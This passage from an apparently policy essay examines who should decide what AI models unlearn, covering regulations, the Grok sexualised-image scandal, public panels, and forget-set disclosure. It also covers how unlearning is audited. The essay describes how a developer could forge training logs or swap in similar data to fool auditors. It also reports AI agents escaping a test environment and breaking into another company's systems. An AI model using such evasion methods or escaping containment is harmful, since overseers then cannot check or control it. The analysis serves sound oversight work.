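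Even that share could matter a great deal in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post favourable to the proposal, raises the question of what would have happened to data from the first days of the outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. This answers most of the objection, but someone has to recognise the outbreak first, and they may need the earliest data to do so.

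Experts also disagree about scope. Jaime Yassif, of the non-profit NTI, says it is still unclear whether controls should cover only human pathogens or a wider range of biological data. Researchers behind the proposal discussed in a Lawfare interview how much harder it is to classify data by what a model could learn from it than by which pathogen it describes. A list of pathogens is simple to check, but it would treat harmless and dangerous measurements of the same virus alike.

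### Institutes and industry bodies

Government AI institutes supply a different kind of expertise, mostly by testing what companies have built. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable's safeguards before and after the June update and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. Anthropic has promised government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards for testing before release. An institute could similarly test an unlearned model by trying to recover what the company says it removed, using specialists and sometimes classified knowledge that the company lacks.

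Industry and expert bodies can also write common standards. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes risk levels for tools, criteria for who counts as a legitimate user, and ways to verify users. Trusted-access programmes could use these instead of each inventing its own. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things.

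Similar questions could help experts choose a forget set. Removing a fact gains little if it is in every textbook. The case for removal is much stronger when a fact is hard to find elsewhere and would give a skilled attacker new options. However, companies that help write the standard might prefer one that their own models already meet.

### What expertise does not settle

An expert can know one side of a problem very well and little about the other. A biosecurity specialist may recognize how an attacker could use a paper on viral vectors but have no idea how many patients are waiting for the treatment it describes. Adding lawyers and ethicists to a board helps, but the proposed Pathogen Data Board still has no seats reserved for patients or farmers. Appeals and a narrow scope reduce the damage from a mistake, at least for scientists who know a rule has affected them.

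A virologist can estimate how much a document would help an attacker, but has no special authority to decide how much medical research to give up for that protection. Bloomfield and colleagues say their levels are ranked by the ratio of risk to benefit, so the experts who set them are already making part of that decision. Those experts could make their decision easier for others to judge by publishing the risk and benefit estimates separately.

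The problem is worse for political and moral content. Experts can check a model's claims about Tiananmen Square or the nursing workforce, but they have no special authority to decide which political views it should present or what counts as unbiased. A panel of experts on these subjects would mostly reflect the values of whoever appointed it.

### Which targets suit which decision-maker

Developers have the strongest claim over the everyday behaviour of their own products, such as flattery, rudeness and needless refusals. The harm falls largely on customers, who can see it and switch to another product, and the company can usually reverse a mistake. Developers also have some claim over cybersecurity, because the boundary between allowed and blocked requests changes quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic began to let Fable users look for software flaws but continued to block requests to write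 exploits. A board that met twice a year would struggle to keep up with such changes, although outside experts could set the criteria and test the results.

Experts have the strongest claim to decide what is removed for a narrow set of biological and chemical weapons hazards. Most of the people at risk are not customers, few of them could recognise a dangerous protocol, and one careless company could undo the others' precautions. The claim is stronger for BDL-4, which concerns changes that make a potential pandemic virus worse, than for BDL-1, which includes viruses that infect ordinary crops.

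Neither developers nor experts have much authority beyond the facts on bias, political speech and sexual content between adults. Developers can at least argue that people are free to choose between models with different values, such as DeepSeek's R1 and the versions that Perplexity and Microsoft retrained. That choice matters only if the models really differ and people can find out what each company has removed.

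## The case for governments or the public deciding

Governments often decide how much of something useful to give up for safety, such as when they set speed limits or license medicines. Voters who dislike the result can replace an elected government, but they can't replace Anthropic's management or a board of biosecurity experts.

A law can also apply to every company. Without one, a company that removes dangerous knowledge from its models may lose customers to a company that doesn't, and an attacker needs only one developer careless enough to leave it in. A government can force an unwilling company to act by fining it, demanding its records or blocking its product.

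These advantages have limits. People use models across borders, so a rule made in Brussels can affect what a student in Nairobi can ask, even though she has no vote there. Some governments, such as China's, have leaders who don't face contested elections. And no government can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### What the rules require

The table lists the main duty in each rule or official demand that China, the EU or the US had issued by late 2026.

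| Rule | Main duty | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures, 2023 | On finding illegal content, "employ measures such as model optimization training to make corrections" | Behaviour, with further training as one method |
| China's national standard, 2025 | Keep the share of acceptable output at "not less than 90 percent" | Behaviour, and data filtering as a method |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" | Neither |
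| EU code of practice, 2025 | Use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | Kinds of risk, with methods only as examples |
| EU ban on sexualised deepfakes, 2026 | Have safeguards "to reliably prevent that generation or manipulation" | Behaviour |
| US procurement order, 2025 | Supply models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools" | Behaviour |
| US state attorneys general's letter, 2025 | Run "reasonable and appropriate safety tests" for sycophantic and delusional output | Behaviour |

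None of these requires a company to remove knowledge that a model has learned. A company could satisfy any of them by suppressing the unwanted output well enough.

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, report it to the authorities, and correct the model through measures such as "model optimization training", a term broad enough to include unlearning, refusal training or ordinary fine-tuning.

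The national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is much more specific. It lists 31 risks, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, nine kinds of discrimination, breaches of copyright and damage to someone's reputation. None of the 31 explicitly mentions biological weapons or hacking. The standard accepts output that contains none of these risks, and it defines output as what the model produces before any further processing. Filtering the finished answers would therefore not help a model pass, but unlearning might.

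Unlearning could also make a model fail the standard, which describes one set of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The second set covers China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A model that had lost its knowledge of modern Chinese history, or refused to discuss it, would do badly on these questions.

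The standard mentions machine unlearning by name only once, as a possible way to deal with backdoors. But *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) concludes that current unlearning methods mostly fail against deliberately corrupted training data. The standard relies more on filtering. Developers must filter all training data and can't use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". The standard's translators doubt how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, given the competition between Chinese AI companies.

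The EU's AI Act leaves the choice of method to the company. Marino and colleagues found six ways unlearning might help a company comply, including by reducing bias and dangerous output. They also found that it can't correct a bias that comes from missing data, because it can only remove what a model has learned. They assume that if a developer trained on a book whose owner had opted out, unlearning the book later would not undo the breach. They want lawmakers to state explicitly that unlearning is an acceptable way to comply.

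The voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet the Act's duties for the most capable models. Its first draft listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. The final version requires every company that signs to assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Its examples of safeguards include filtering training data, checking inputs and outputs, and training a model to refuse. Unlearning could count too, but safeguards have to withstand attacks, including further training, given how the company releases the model. RMU would probably not meet that standard for an open-weight model, since its developers found that a little more training restored the lost knowledge. It might be useful as one of several safeguards for a model that stays on the company's servers.

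The newest EU rule is also the most precise about behaviour. It took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The text, reproduced in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks the law if its system is intended to generate such material, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards and such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

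A provider could comply by making the model unable to produce these images, or by keeping the ability and adding safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Unlearning would be a clumsy way to apply a rule about consent, because a model's weights can't show whether the woman in a photograph agreed. The model would have to lose the ability to make such images of anyone. For an open-weight model, though, unlearning might protect the provider even if other people could reverse it, provided a court accepted that the retraining needed to do so was a "significant technical modification".

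The US rules are narrower and vaguer. President Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers only language models that federal agencies buy. Companies must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company could try to use unlearning to remove a political slant, but it could also comply by disclosing its system prompt or the specification it trains the model to follow. Unlearning could break the rule if a company chose a forget set to favour one side without disclosing it.

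In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. They asked for testing, independent audits, published response times and warnings to users who had received harmful answers. Unlearning might help a model pass the tests, but it would not meet the other requests. The letter is not a law, but the attorneys general can sue under their states' laws. In the summer of 2026, the Federal Trade Commission began a separate inquiry into whether Anthropic and OpenAI had broken consumer protection law.

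### Regulators and Grok's sexualised images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users' posts on the social network X. In late 2025, people began posting photographs of women and children and asking Grok to undress them. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. More than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), at least 23,000 of the images that Grok made and X spread showed child sexual abuse.

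On 5 January 2026, Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, asked X to explain how this had happened. X answered by the deadline of 9 January, though Ofcom later declined to publish the reply. X also limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers, but those subscribers could still abuse it. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 12 January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act to protect people from illegal content.

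Three days later, Ofcom reported that X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but continued its investigation. X had described limits on what users could do with Grok, but did not indicate that xAI had removed the ability from the model. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok would still make sexualised images of people in photographs, even when told that those people had not consented.

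Ofcom's powers were also limited. The Online Safety Act mainly covers services where people share content with one another, so it applied to images that Grok posted on X. It did not let Ofcom investigate illegal images that people created in Grok's separate app. Ofcom confirmed in *Freedom of Information request*, its answer to a request made in January, that it had issued no notice of contravention to X or xAI. Nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom was still publishing updates on it.

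The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok, although X had built it into the platform. One report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A platform that chooses what to include in its own risk report can leave out its most dangerous feature. The European Commission told X to preserve its internal documents about Grok and opened an investigation in late January, but the investigation had not produced a result by early December.

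Political pressure and publicity changed the product in ten days, while neither formal investigation had produced a penalty after almost a year. The new EU ban is partly a response to the scandal, but Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law more than it needed to enforce its existing ones. The day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU.

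Even so, the case supports the argument for compulsion, because a better unlearning method would not have helped if xAI did not want to use it. Vergnolle cites reports that for most of 2025 xAI's safety team had only two or three people, for a chatbot with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. She argues that Grok's safeguards were missing because the company had removed them, or never built them, to gain speed, edginess and market value. Developers already knew how to make a model worse at producing explicit images, since Stability AI had filtered them out of Stable Diffusion 2.0's training data more than three years earlier.

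### A power to remove harm is a power to censor

A government that can order a company to remove abusive images can also order it to remove criticism. A single article of China's Interim Measures forbids obscenity, ethnic hatred and content "harming the nation's image", and the duty to correct the model applies equally to all of them. According to the introduction to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of a related draft standard on labelling data, "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. DeepSeek helped draft the national standard, and its R1 model had the kind of restrictions that Perplexity and Microsoft later trained out of it.

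Unlearning could make such censorship harder to notice. Someone who asks a model about Tiananmen Square and is refused an answer can see that the subject is off limits. A model that had lost its knowledge of the killings might instead describe June 1989 as uneventful, and the user would have no reason to look further. Aslam and colleagues warn that powerful actors could use unlearning to create "digital amnesia" for political or commercial ends.

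Democratic governments can also politicise these decisions. The American procurement order requires neutrality but calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma, which is itself one side of a political dispute. A later president could keep the order and replace that example with another. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reports that Musk accused the British government of wanting to suppress free speech. That argument is a weak defence of images that undress children, but a stronger one against rules on hateful or misleading speech, where people disagree much more about what is harmful.

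Defenders of government rules can reply that the danger depends on how a law limits the people who enforce it. The EU ban defines the images it covers and excludes edits that don't expose more of a person's body. A company can also challenge a decision in court. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that X has asked the EU's General Court to cancel a €120 million fine for breaking other parts of the EU's rules on online content, including through its misleading blue checkmarks. The US Justice Department has applied to support X in the case. The court challenge makes enforcement harder, but it also requires the European Commission to defend its decision before judges it doesn't control.

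These limits slow enforcement. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026), who leads Ofcom's online safety work, explains that Ofcom needs a court order before it can have a service blocked. It also has to show that the breach is still going on, so a site can avoid an order by shutting out British users and then reopen to them later. Griffiths suggests letting Ofcom require urgent action on an interim basis, "with appropriate limits and safeguards". Such a power would have been useful in January 2026, but a government could also use it to silence a critic before an election.

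Courts are also better at reviewing output than at reviewing weights. A judge can look at an image and decide whether it breaks the law. If a regulator wrongly orders a company to block something, the company can unblock it the same day. But if the regulator orders the company to remove a subject from its model's weights, a judge can't easily see what else the model lost, and users may never find out. This is a good reason for governments to write laws about what a system does, as the EU ban does, and to order removal from the weights only for narrow hazards where a filter would not be enough. Even then, the order should be public, though the forget set for a weapon may have to stay secret.

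### Asking the public

Elections happen every few years and cover hundreds of issues at once, and hardly anyone votes based on what a chatbot should know. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried asking people directly.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults how an AI model should behave. The participants, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region, used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted them into two groups by how they voted and identified the statements that both groups supported. Anthropic's researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, merged similar ones and rewrote the result as training instructions, which they called a public constitution.

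About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The researchers trained one small model on each document. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test. So public input can shape a model without making it less useful, at least at that size. But this was a research model, and the effect on Anthropic's products was small. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had taken one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

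In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from around the world to rank possible answers to questions on contested subjects and explain their choices. It compared their rankings with the answers favoured by its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The two mostly agreed. Where they disagreed, OpenAI drafted changes to the Model Spec and adopted some of those changes. Because the exercise changed the document, it is harder to know how much it changed any particular model.

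In both exercises, the company chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided which to adopt. Anthropic's sample was also entirely American, although people in many countries use Claude. People from other cultures might have disagreed with some of the results, as Saakyan and colleagues found with safety ratings.

The way Anthropic selected statements is a more serious obstacle to using this method for unlearning. Anthropic looked for agreement between the two groups, so it left out statements that divided them, such as those on whether an AI should put the common good before individual rights. That is reasonable for a constitution, which doesn't have to address every disputed point. But whoever builds a forget set must decide whether to include each virology document, even if the groups disagree.

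### Three kinds of forgetting

A representative sample may also miss the people with the most at stake. Aslam and colleagues start with those people instead. They ask what someone who wants a model to forget something is entitled to, and distinguish three kinds of forgetting.

The strongest form of removal is for the model never to have learned the information, or to forget it so exactly that it might as well never have learned it. Aslam and colleagues compare a model that holds the information to a state that collects detailed records of where its citizens go. A citizen might object to the state having the records at all, even with a perfect guarantee that nobody will ever use them. If someone objects to a model on the same grounds, only retraining it without the data, or an equivalent procedure, would resolve the objection.

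Approximate unlearning makes a model forget something it has learned, but only imperfectly. Aslam and colleagues imagine a man called Dorian whom anonymous posts falsely accused of fraud. The posts are gone from the web, but a language model learned from them and repeats the accusation when people ask about him. Dorian wants the model to forget the accusation but retain the fact that he is a skilled gardener. Aslam and colleagues apply the philosopher Rima Basu's idea of a duty to forget. Basu argues that people should sometimes let go of facts that would unfairly define someone, much as courts expunge juvenile records. Approximate unlearning might reduce the harm to Dorian, but if a rephrased question brings the accusation back, the developer hasn't met the duty.

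Suppression, the weakest kind, means knowing something and not acting on it. When programmers found that GitHub's coding assistant Copilot could reproduce other people's code almost exactly, GitHub added a filter that blocks matches to public code and left the model unchanged. Aslam and colleagues connect suppression to a responsibility to use knowledge carefully. Suppression addresses complaints about what the model does, but not about what the developer took.

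Developers often reply that exact forgetting costs too much. Aslam and colleagues appeal to the principle that people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do. Nobody can demand that a friend erase an embarrassing memory, because the friend can't. A company can retrain a model, so the demand at least makes sense, and the burden is on the company to explain why the cost outweighs the claim. The argument doesn't show that a company must retrain whenever someone asks, since retraining a leading model for every complaint would be absurd, even though it is possible.

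The distinction also helps with safety, because different people harmed by the same model can have different claims. A woman whom Grok has depicted undressed wants it to stop making such images of her, and a filter that worked would achieve that. If a developer had also trained a model on photographs of a child's abuse, as a lawsuit accuses xAI of doing, the person in those photographs could fairly object to any model trained on them, even if its outputs were harmless. Most people don't object to a model containing knowledge of virology that could be used for weapons. They want protection from an attack, so they care whether the safeguard works.

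Aslam and colleagues recommend that regulations specify which kind of forgetting they require, but none of the rules in the table does. It is hard to decide between conflicting claims, such as an artist's wish for a model to lose her style and a user's wish to keep it, and Aslam and colleagues leave open how to negotiate such disagreements. Marino and colleagues warn that people could also abuse the process by making false requests. For example, a politician might claim that an accurate report of fraud was as false as the posts about Dorian.

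### Could a public panel choose a forget set?

Members of the public could decide how much useful knowledge to give up, which experts have no authority to decide for them. Experts would still need to sort virology papers by how much each would help an attacker. The public lacks the training, and letting 1,000 strangers read instructions for making a virus more contagious would defeat the purpose of removing them from a model.

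Return to the 1,000 documents that Ana, Ben and Chloe reviewed. Experts could tell a panel what each possible forget set would remove, and ask every member for w, the number of useful documents they would give up to remove one dangerous document. Suppose the answers look like this:

| Value of w | Forget set it implies | Share of panel |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5 | Ana's, 40 documents | 30% |
| 2.5 to 11.5 | Ben's, 200 documents | 25% |
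| 11.5 to 50 | Chloe's, 400 documents | 35% |
| Above 50 | All 1,000 documents | 10% |

If each person votes for one forget set and the most popular one wins, the panel chooses Chloe's, and vaccine researchers lose 40% of the documents they need. If the panel instead compares the forget sets two at a time, Ben's beats Ana's by 70% to 30% and Chloe's by 55% to 45%, and researchers lose only 17%. If the organisers average everyone's w, a few very worried people can decide the result. If the last 10% all answered 1,000, the average would be at least 100, and the model would lose all its virology. The same opinions can therefore produce three different forget sets depending on the voting method, so whoever designs the vote chooses among them.

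Comparing the sets in pairs is the most defensible of these methods, because no other forget set would beat the winner in a head-to-head vote, but it needs a large panel. With 1,000 randomly chosen members, the margin of error on Ben's 55% is about 3 percentage points, so his lead over Chloe is probably real, whereas with 100 members it is about 10 points, and chance could have produced the lead.

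A larger panel wouldn't protect small groups. If one person in 1,000 has a disease that gene therapy might cure, a representative panel of 1,000 will have about one such member. The other 999 may think of viral vectors only as a danger. Patients would need a guaranteed hearing before the vote, and perhaps a right to challenge the result afterwards, like the one scientists would have under the proposal for a Pathogen Data Board.

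With those protections, a public panel could reasonably settle the tradeoff for a weapons hazard, using estimates experts had published in advance. Its decision would also have more influence than Anthropic's or OpenAI's exercises if a law required companies to follow it. For political speech, a panel would be a poor way to choose a forget set, because a majority could vote to make a model forget a minority's history or arguments. A panel could more safely decide how a model should present the different sides, without removing the model's knowledge of them.

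## Whether outsiders can check and contest a removal

Outsiders can hold a company to a chosen forget set only if they know what the company removed, whether the knowledge is gone, and where to object. If a public panel chose Ben's 200 documents but the company quietly used Chloe's 400, a vaccine researcher would notice only that the model had become worse at virology.

### The limits that users could not see

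On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. In a passage Willison quoted, Anthropic said the model would give weaker help with developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Users would not be told that the help was weaker. When Fable's other safeguards blocked a question about biology or hacking, by contrast, users saw a notice and an older model answered.

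Anthropic said its techniques could include altering the user's prompt, adding "steering vectors" (lists of numbers that push the model's activations in a chosen direction) or training a small set of extra weights. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Researchers and policy experts objected to the policy within hours, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes a more practical worry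 that academics could no longer benchmark the model. A researcher who tested Fable on questions about training language models might record a low score without knowing that Anthropic had caused it.

Anthropic apologised the next day and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It said it would send these requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user each time, and would give programs that call the model directly a reason for the refusal. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said it had chosen an invisible safeguard because it could target one more narrowly and release the model sooner. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, it explained, so making one robust takes time. It warned that the visible version might block more harmless requests at first. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

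The limits applied only to requests that Anthropic's systems flagged, and Fable kept its knowledge of how to train language models, so this was not unlearning. But a user who gets a poor answer from an unlearned model also can't tell whether the question was hard, the model never learned the subject, or the company made the model worse. Unlearning also makes this problem harder to fix. When a classifier flags a request, the company can attach a notice to the answer. An unlearned model fails without triggering any flag, so the company has to announce the removal in advance, somewhere users will find it.

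The critics could object only because Anthropic had written the policy down. Another company might conclude that it is safer to write less, which is a reason to require disclosure by law. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who reported filtering their training data described how they did it, how much they removed or precisely how it affected the model.

### Describing a forget set without spreading the hazard

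Disclosing what was removed is harder when the material is dangerous. A list of the papers most useful for making a weapon would save an attacker a lot of reading, and those papers would be well suited to training the knowledge back into an open-weight model. The roughly 24,500 papers in WMDP's biology forget set were already in a public database, but the selection itself is valuable to an attacker.

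Secrecy has drawbacks too. A gene therapist can't object to her field being in the forget set if she doesn't know it's there. Secrecy is also imperfect. Marino and colleagues warn that a model forgetting an item too thoroughly can reveal that the item was in its training data. Someone could search for a secret forget set in a similar way, by looking for subjects on which an otherwise good model does unexpectedly badly.

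The case for secrecy also applies only to some targets. A company that trains a model to avoid a political subject can publish the whole list of topics without helping anyone build a weapon.

A developer could describe the hazardous material it removes without releasing the material itself. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models reveal dangerous biomedical information, takes a similar approach. Its creators plan to release the risk categories, scoring rules, code and overall results to everyone. They describe the 24 main scenarios with placeholders for sensitive names, quantities and procedures, and restrict access to the hazardous originals. A developer could similarly describe a forget set by giving the number of papers on each topic, the rule for choosing them and the neighbouring subjects it deliberately left out.

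The gene therapist could then see that the set covers viral vectors, but she would have to trust the company's description, so someone independent has to see the full set. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and SecureBio have tried a simple version of this with the WMDP biology forget set. On the form *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*, applicants give their affiliations and the names of everyone who might see the papers, and must agree not to pass the set on. CAIS's Hugging Face collection, *WMDP Benchmark*, now lists the biology forget set as well. Li and colleagues released the specialised retain sets publicly. A retain set of harmless biology is of no use to an attacker, so a company has much less reason to hide one.

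A promise not to share may be enough for papers that anyone can find. Auditors could instead read a company's private forget set on a secure computer, as scientists would under the proposal for pathogen data. The company could also publish a cryptographic hash of the set, a short code that anyone with the files can compute but that does not reveal their contents. If the company later showed an auditor a different set, its code would not match the published one.

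### Why the weights cannot prove a deletion

An auditor who has the forget set still has to establish that the company unlearned it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training with or without a particular piece of data can lead to the same weights, so inspecting the final weights is not enough.

Training with or without a given record can produce the same weights because networks learn from batches of examples. At each step, the training program calculates how each example in the batch would change each weight, then applies the average. Suppose a batch contains two records, one that its owner wants deleted, which would raise a certain weight by 0.3, and another that would raise it by 0.1. The weight rises by 0.2. Two records from other people that would raise it by 0.25 and 0.15 have the same effect,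 so the new weight doesn't show which pair the company used.

The company could offer a log that lists the weights and the batch at every step. An auditor would repeat each step and accept it if

‖w_logged − w_repeated‖ ≤ τ

The left side is the distance between the logged weights and the weights the auditor gets. The auditor needs a small tolerance, τ, because different computers round numbers slightly differently.

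A dishonest company could pass this check without retraining. In the log of the original training run, it would replace every batch containing the deleted record with one that has nearly the same average. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They tried it on a small network that reads handwritten digits, choosing the best of many random batches each time. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance was about one-millionth. Larger batches made forging much easier, because averages over many examples vary less.

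Thudi and colleagues compare the problem of checking a removal to a dispute over a castle built from borrowed Lego bricks. If one friend wants her bricks back, the builder can paint them to look like another friend's and claim never to have used hers. The researchers conclude that a company can support only a claim about its procedure. The company has to use a method that would remove the data's influence and give outsiders evidence that it ran the method correctly.

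Researchers disagree about how serious forging is in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) measured the errors that arise when someone honestly repeats a training step and found that existing forgeries often produce errors several orders of magnitude larger. An auditor who set τ low enough would catch these forgeries. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that a randomly chosen data point is extremely unlikely to work as a forgery, so a company would have to search for one that does.

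A stricter tolerance does not stop the more elaborate method that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*. The company retrains the model and keeps an accurate log, but it replaces each deleted example in the original batches with the most similar example it is still allowed to use. The auditor can reproduce every step exactly, even though the model learns much of what the deleted data would have taught it. How much it learns depends on how similar the substitutes are to the deleted examples.

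The same trick defeats a test in which data owners plant examples with a secret trigger, ask the company to delete them and then check whether the trigger still works. Zhang and colleagues note that the trick depends on the company choosing its batches. Using the whole dataset at every step would prevent this, but that is impractical for a large model. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against both random and nearest-neighbour substitutes. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a company prove that it followed a procedure without revealing the data.

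An accurate log of the procedure is not enough when the removed knowledge is dangerous, because even a model retrained without the data may infer that knowledge from the data that remain. An auditor concerned with weapons therefore has to test what the model can do as well as verify the procedure, which would be enough for an auditor concerned with privacy.

### Testing the method and the model

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test the unlearning method by dividing some data into small groups and picking about half of them at random. They train a model with those groups included, unlearn them and ask the auditor to guess from the result which groups they picked. If the method works perfectly, the auditor does no better than chance. From the number of correct guesses over many rounds, they calculate a minimum for ε, the number that limits how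 far unlearning can differ from retraining.

For methods with a mathematical guarantee, the test found very small minimum values of ε, so it gave no reason to doubt them. For common methods without one, such as gradient ascent, the minimum was often above 50. The limit on the ratio of probabilities is e^ε, so an ε of 50 would allow some results to be about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, which is no protection. The tests used small images and Shakespeare's text. The auditor also has to run the whole training and unlearning procedure repeatedly, which would be too expensive for a leading commercial model.

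Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, inspects a single model instead. The test borrows from police work, where an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger reaction. Here the examiner gives the model a question with several possible answers and reads its activations at the end of each one. Each answer gets a score

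r = x · w

where x is the list of activations for that answer, and w is the average difference between right and wrong answers on questions the model is known to answer correctly. The answer with the highest r is the one the model seems to recognise.

When Dingeto told eight models to hide what they knew, the test still picked out the right answer 70% to 87% of the time. On questions whose answers the models did not know, the rate was 28% to 40%. After unlearning with RMU or NPO, the rate fell to about that lower level, which Dingeto takes as a sign that the knowledge was gone.

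The November 2026 tests found suppressed knowledge in models unlearned with NPO, and Dingeto accepts that further training can bring some of it back. So although a high score on this test is good evidence that a model retains suppressed knowledge, a low score is weak evidence that it retains none. A company could also train a model to defeat the test.

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, treats this as a general problem, because a dishonest provider controls the whole training process and can alter the data, edit the logs or adjust the final model until it passes the auditor's check. The test suggested at the end of the case against unlearning, planting invented facts among virology texts before training, has the same weakness. If the company knows which facts are invented, it can remove those and leave the virology, so an outsider would have to write them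 and keep the list secret.

### How much access auditors get

Different checks need different access:

| What the auditor wants to know | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does the model answer hazardous questions, however someone words them? | Permission to send many prompts |
| Does it recognise answers that it doesn't give? | Its activations and, for some tests, the version before unlearning |
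| How much training brings the knowledge back? | The weights, or a service for training the model further |
| Did the company follow the procedure it described? | The forget set, training data and logs |

Auditors with black-box access can only query a model and see its outputs, while white-box access includes its weights and activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion, and that access to internals, training data and internal test results is currently very limited. According to *Seamless Deception* (2026), black-box access is not enough for a reliable audit of what a model knows, so auditors should receive the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access and would reserve the fullest for cases such as a big jump in capability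 or a release that depends on the evaluation's result. The EU's code of practice asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which leaves a lot to interpretation.

Companies may resist giving auditors white-box access because it could expose trade secrets and, if the model has dangerous knowledge, give thieves another target. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, asked whether an auditor could make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. For measuring whether a classifier treated two groups differently, these helped more than access did. But for detecting that a developer had reported a false response, access to the model's internal layers was decisive. Checking a removal is closer to the second task, because the auditor can't assume that the model's answers reflect the knowledge it contains.

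Goyal and colleagues also describe how limited an outside investigation can be. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, did not require a report, because it defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. A disputed forget set will probably get less scrutiny than this break-in did.

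### When a removal fails or goes too far

Several companies may share responsibility for one failure. Suppose a developer unlearns virology from a model and releases the weights. A second company fine-tunes the model on ordinary text for its own product and unintentionally restores the knowledge. Wikipedia text had this effect in O'Brien and colleagues' tests of Circuit Breakers. A third company, the deployer, offers the fine-tuned model as a chatbot, and someone uses it to plan an attack.

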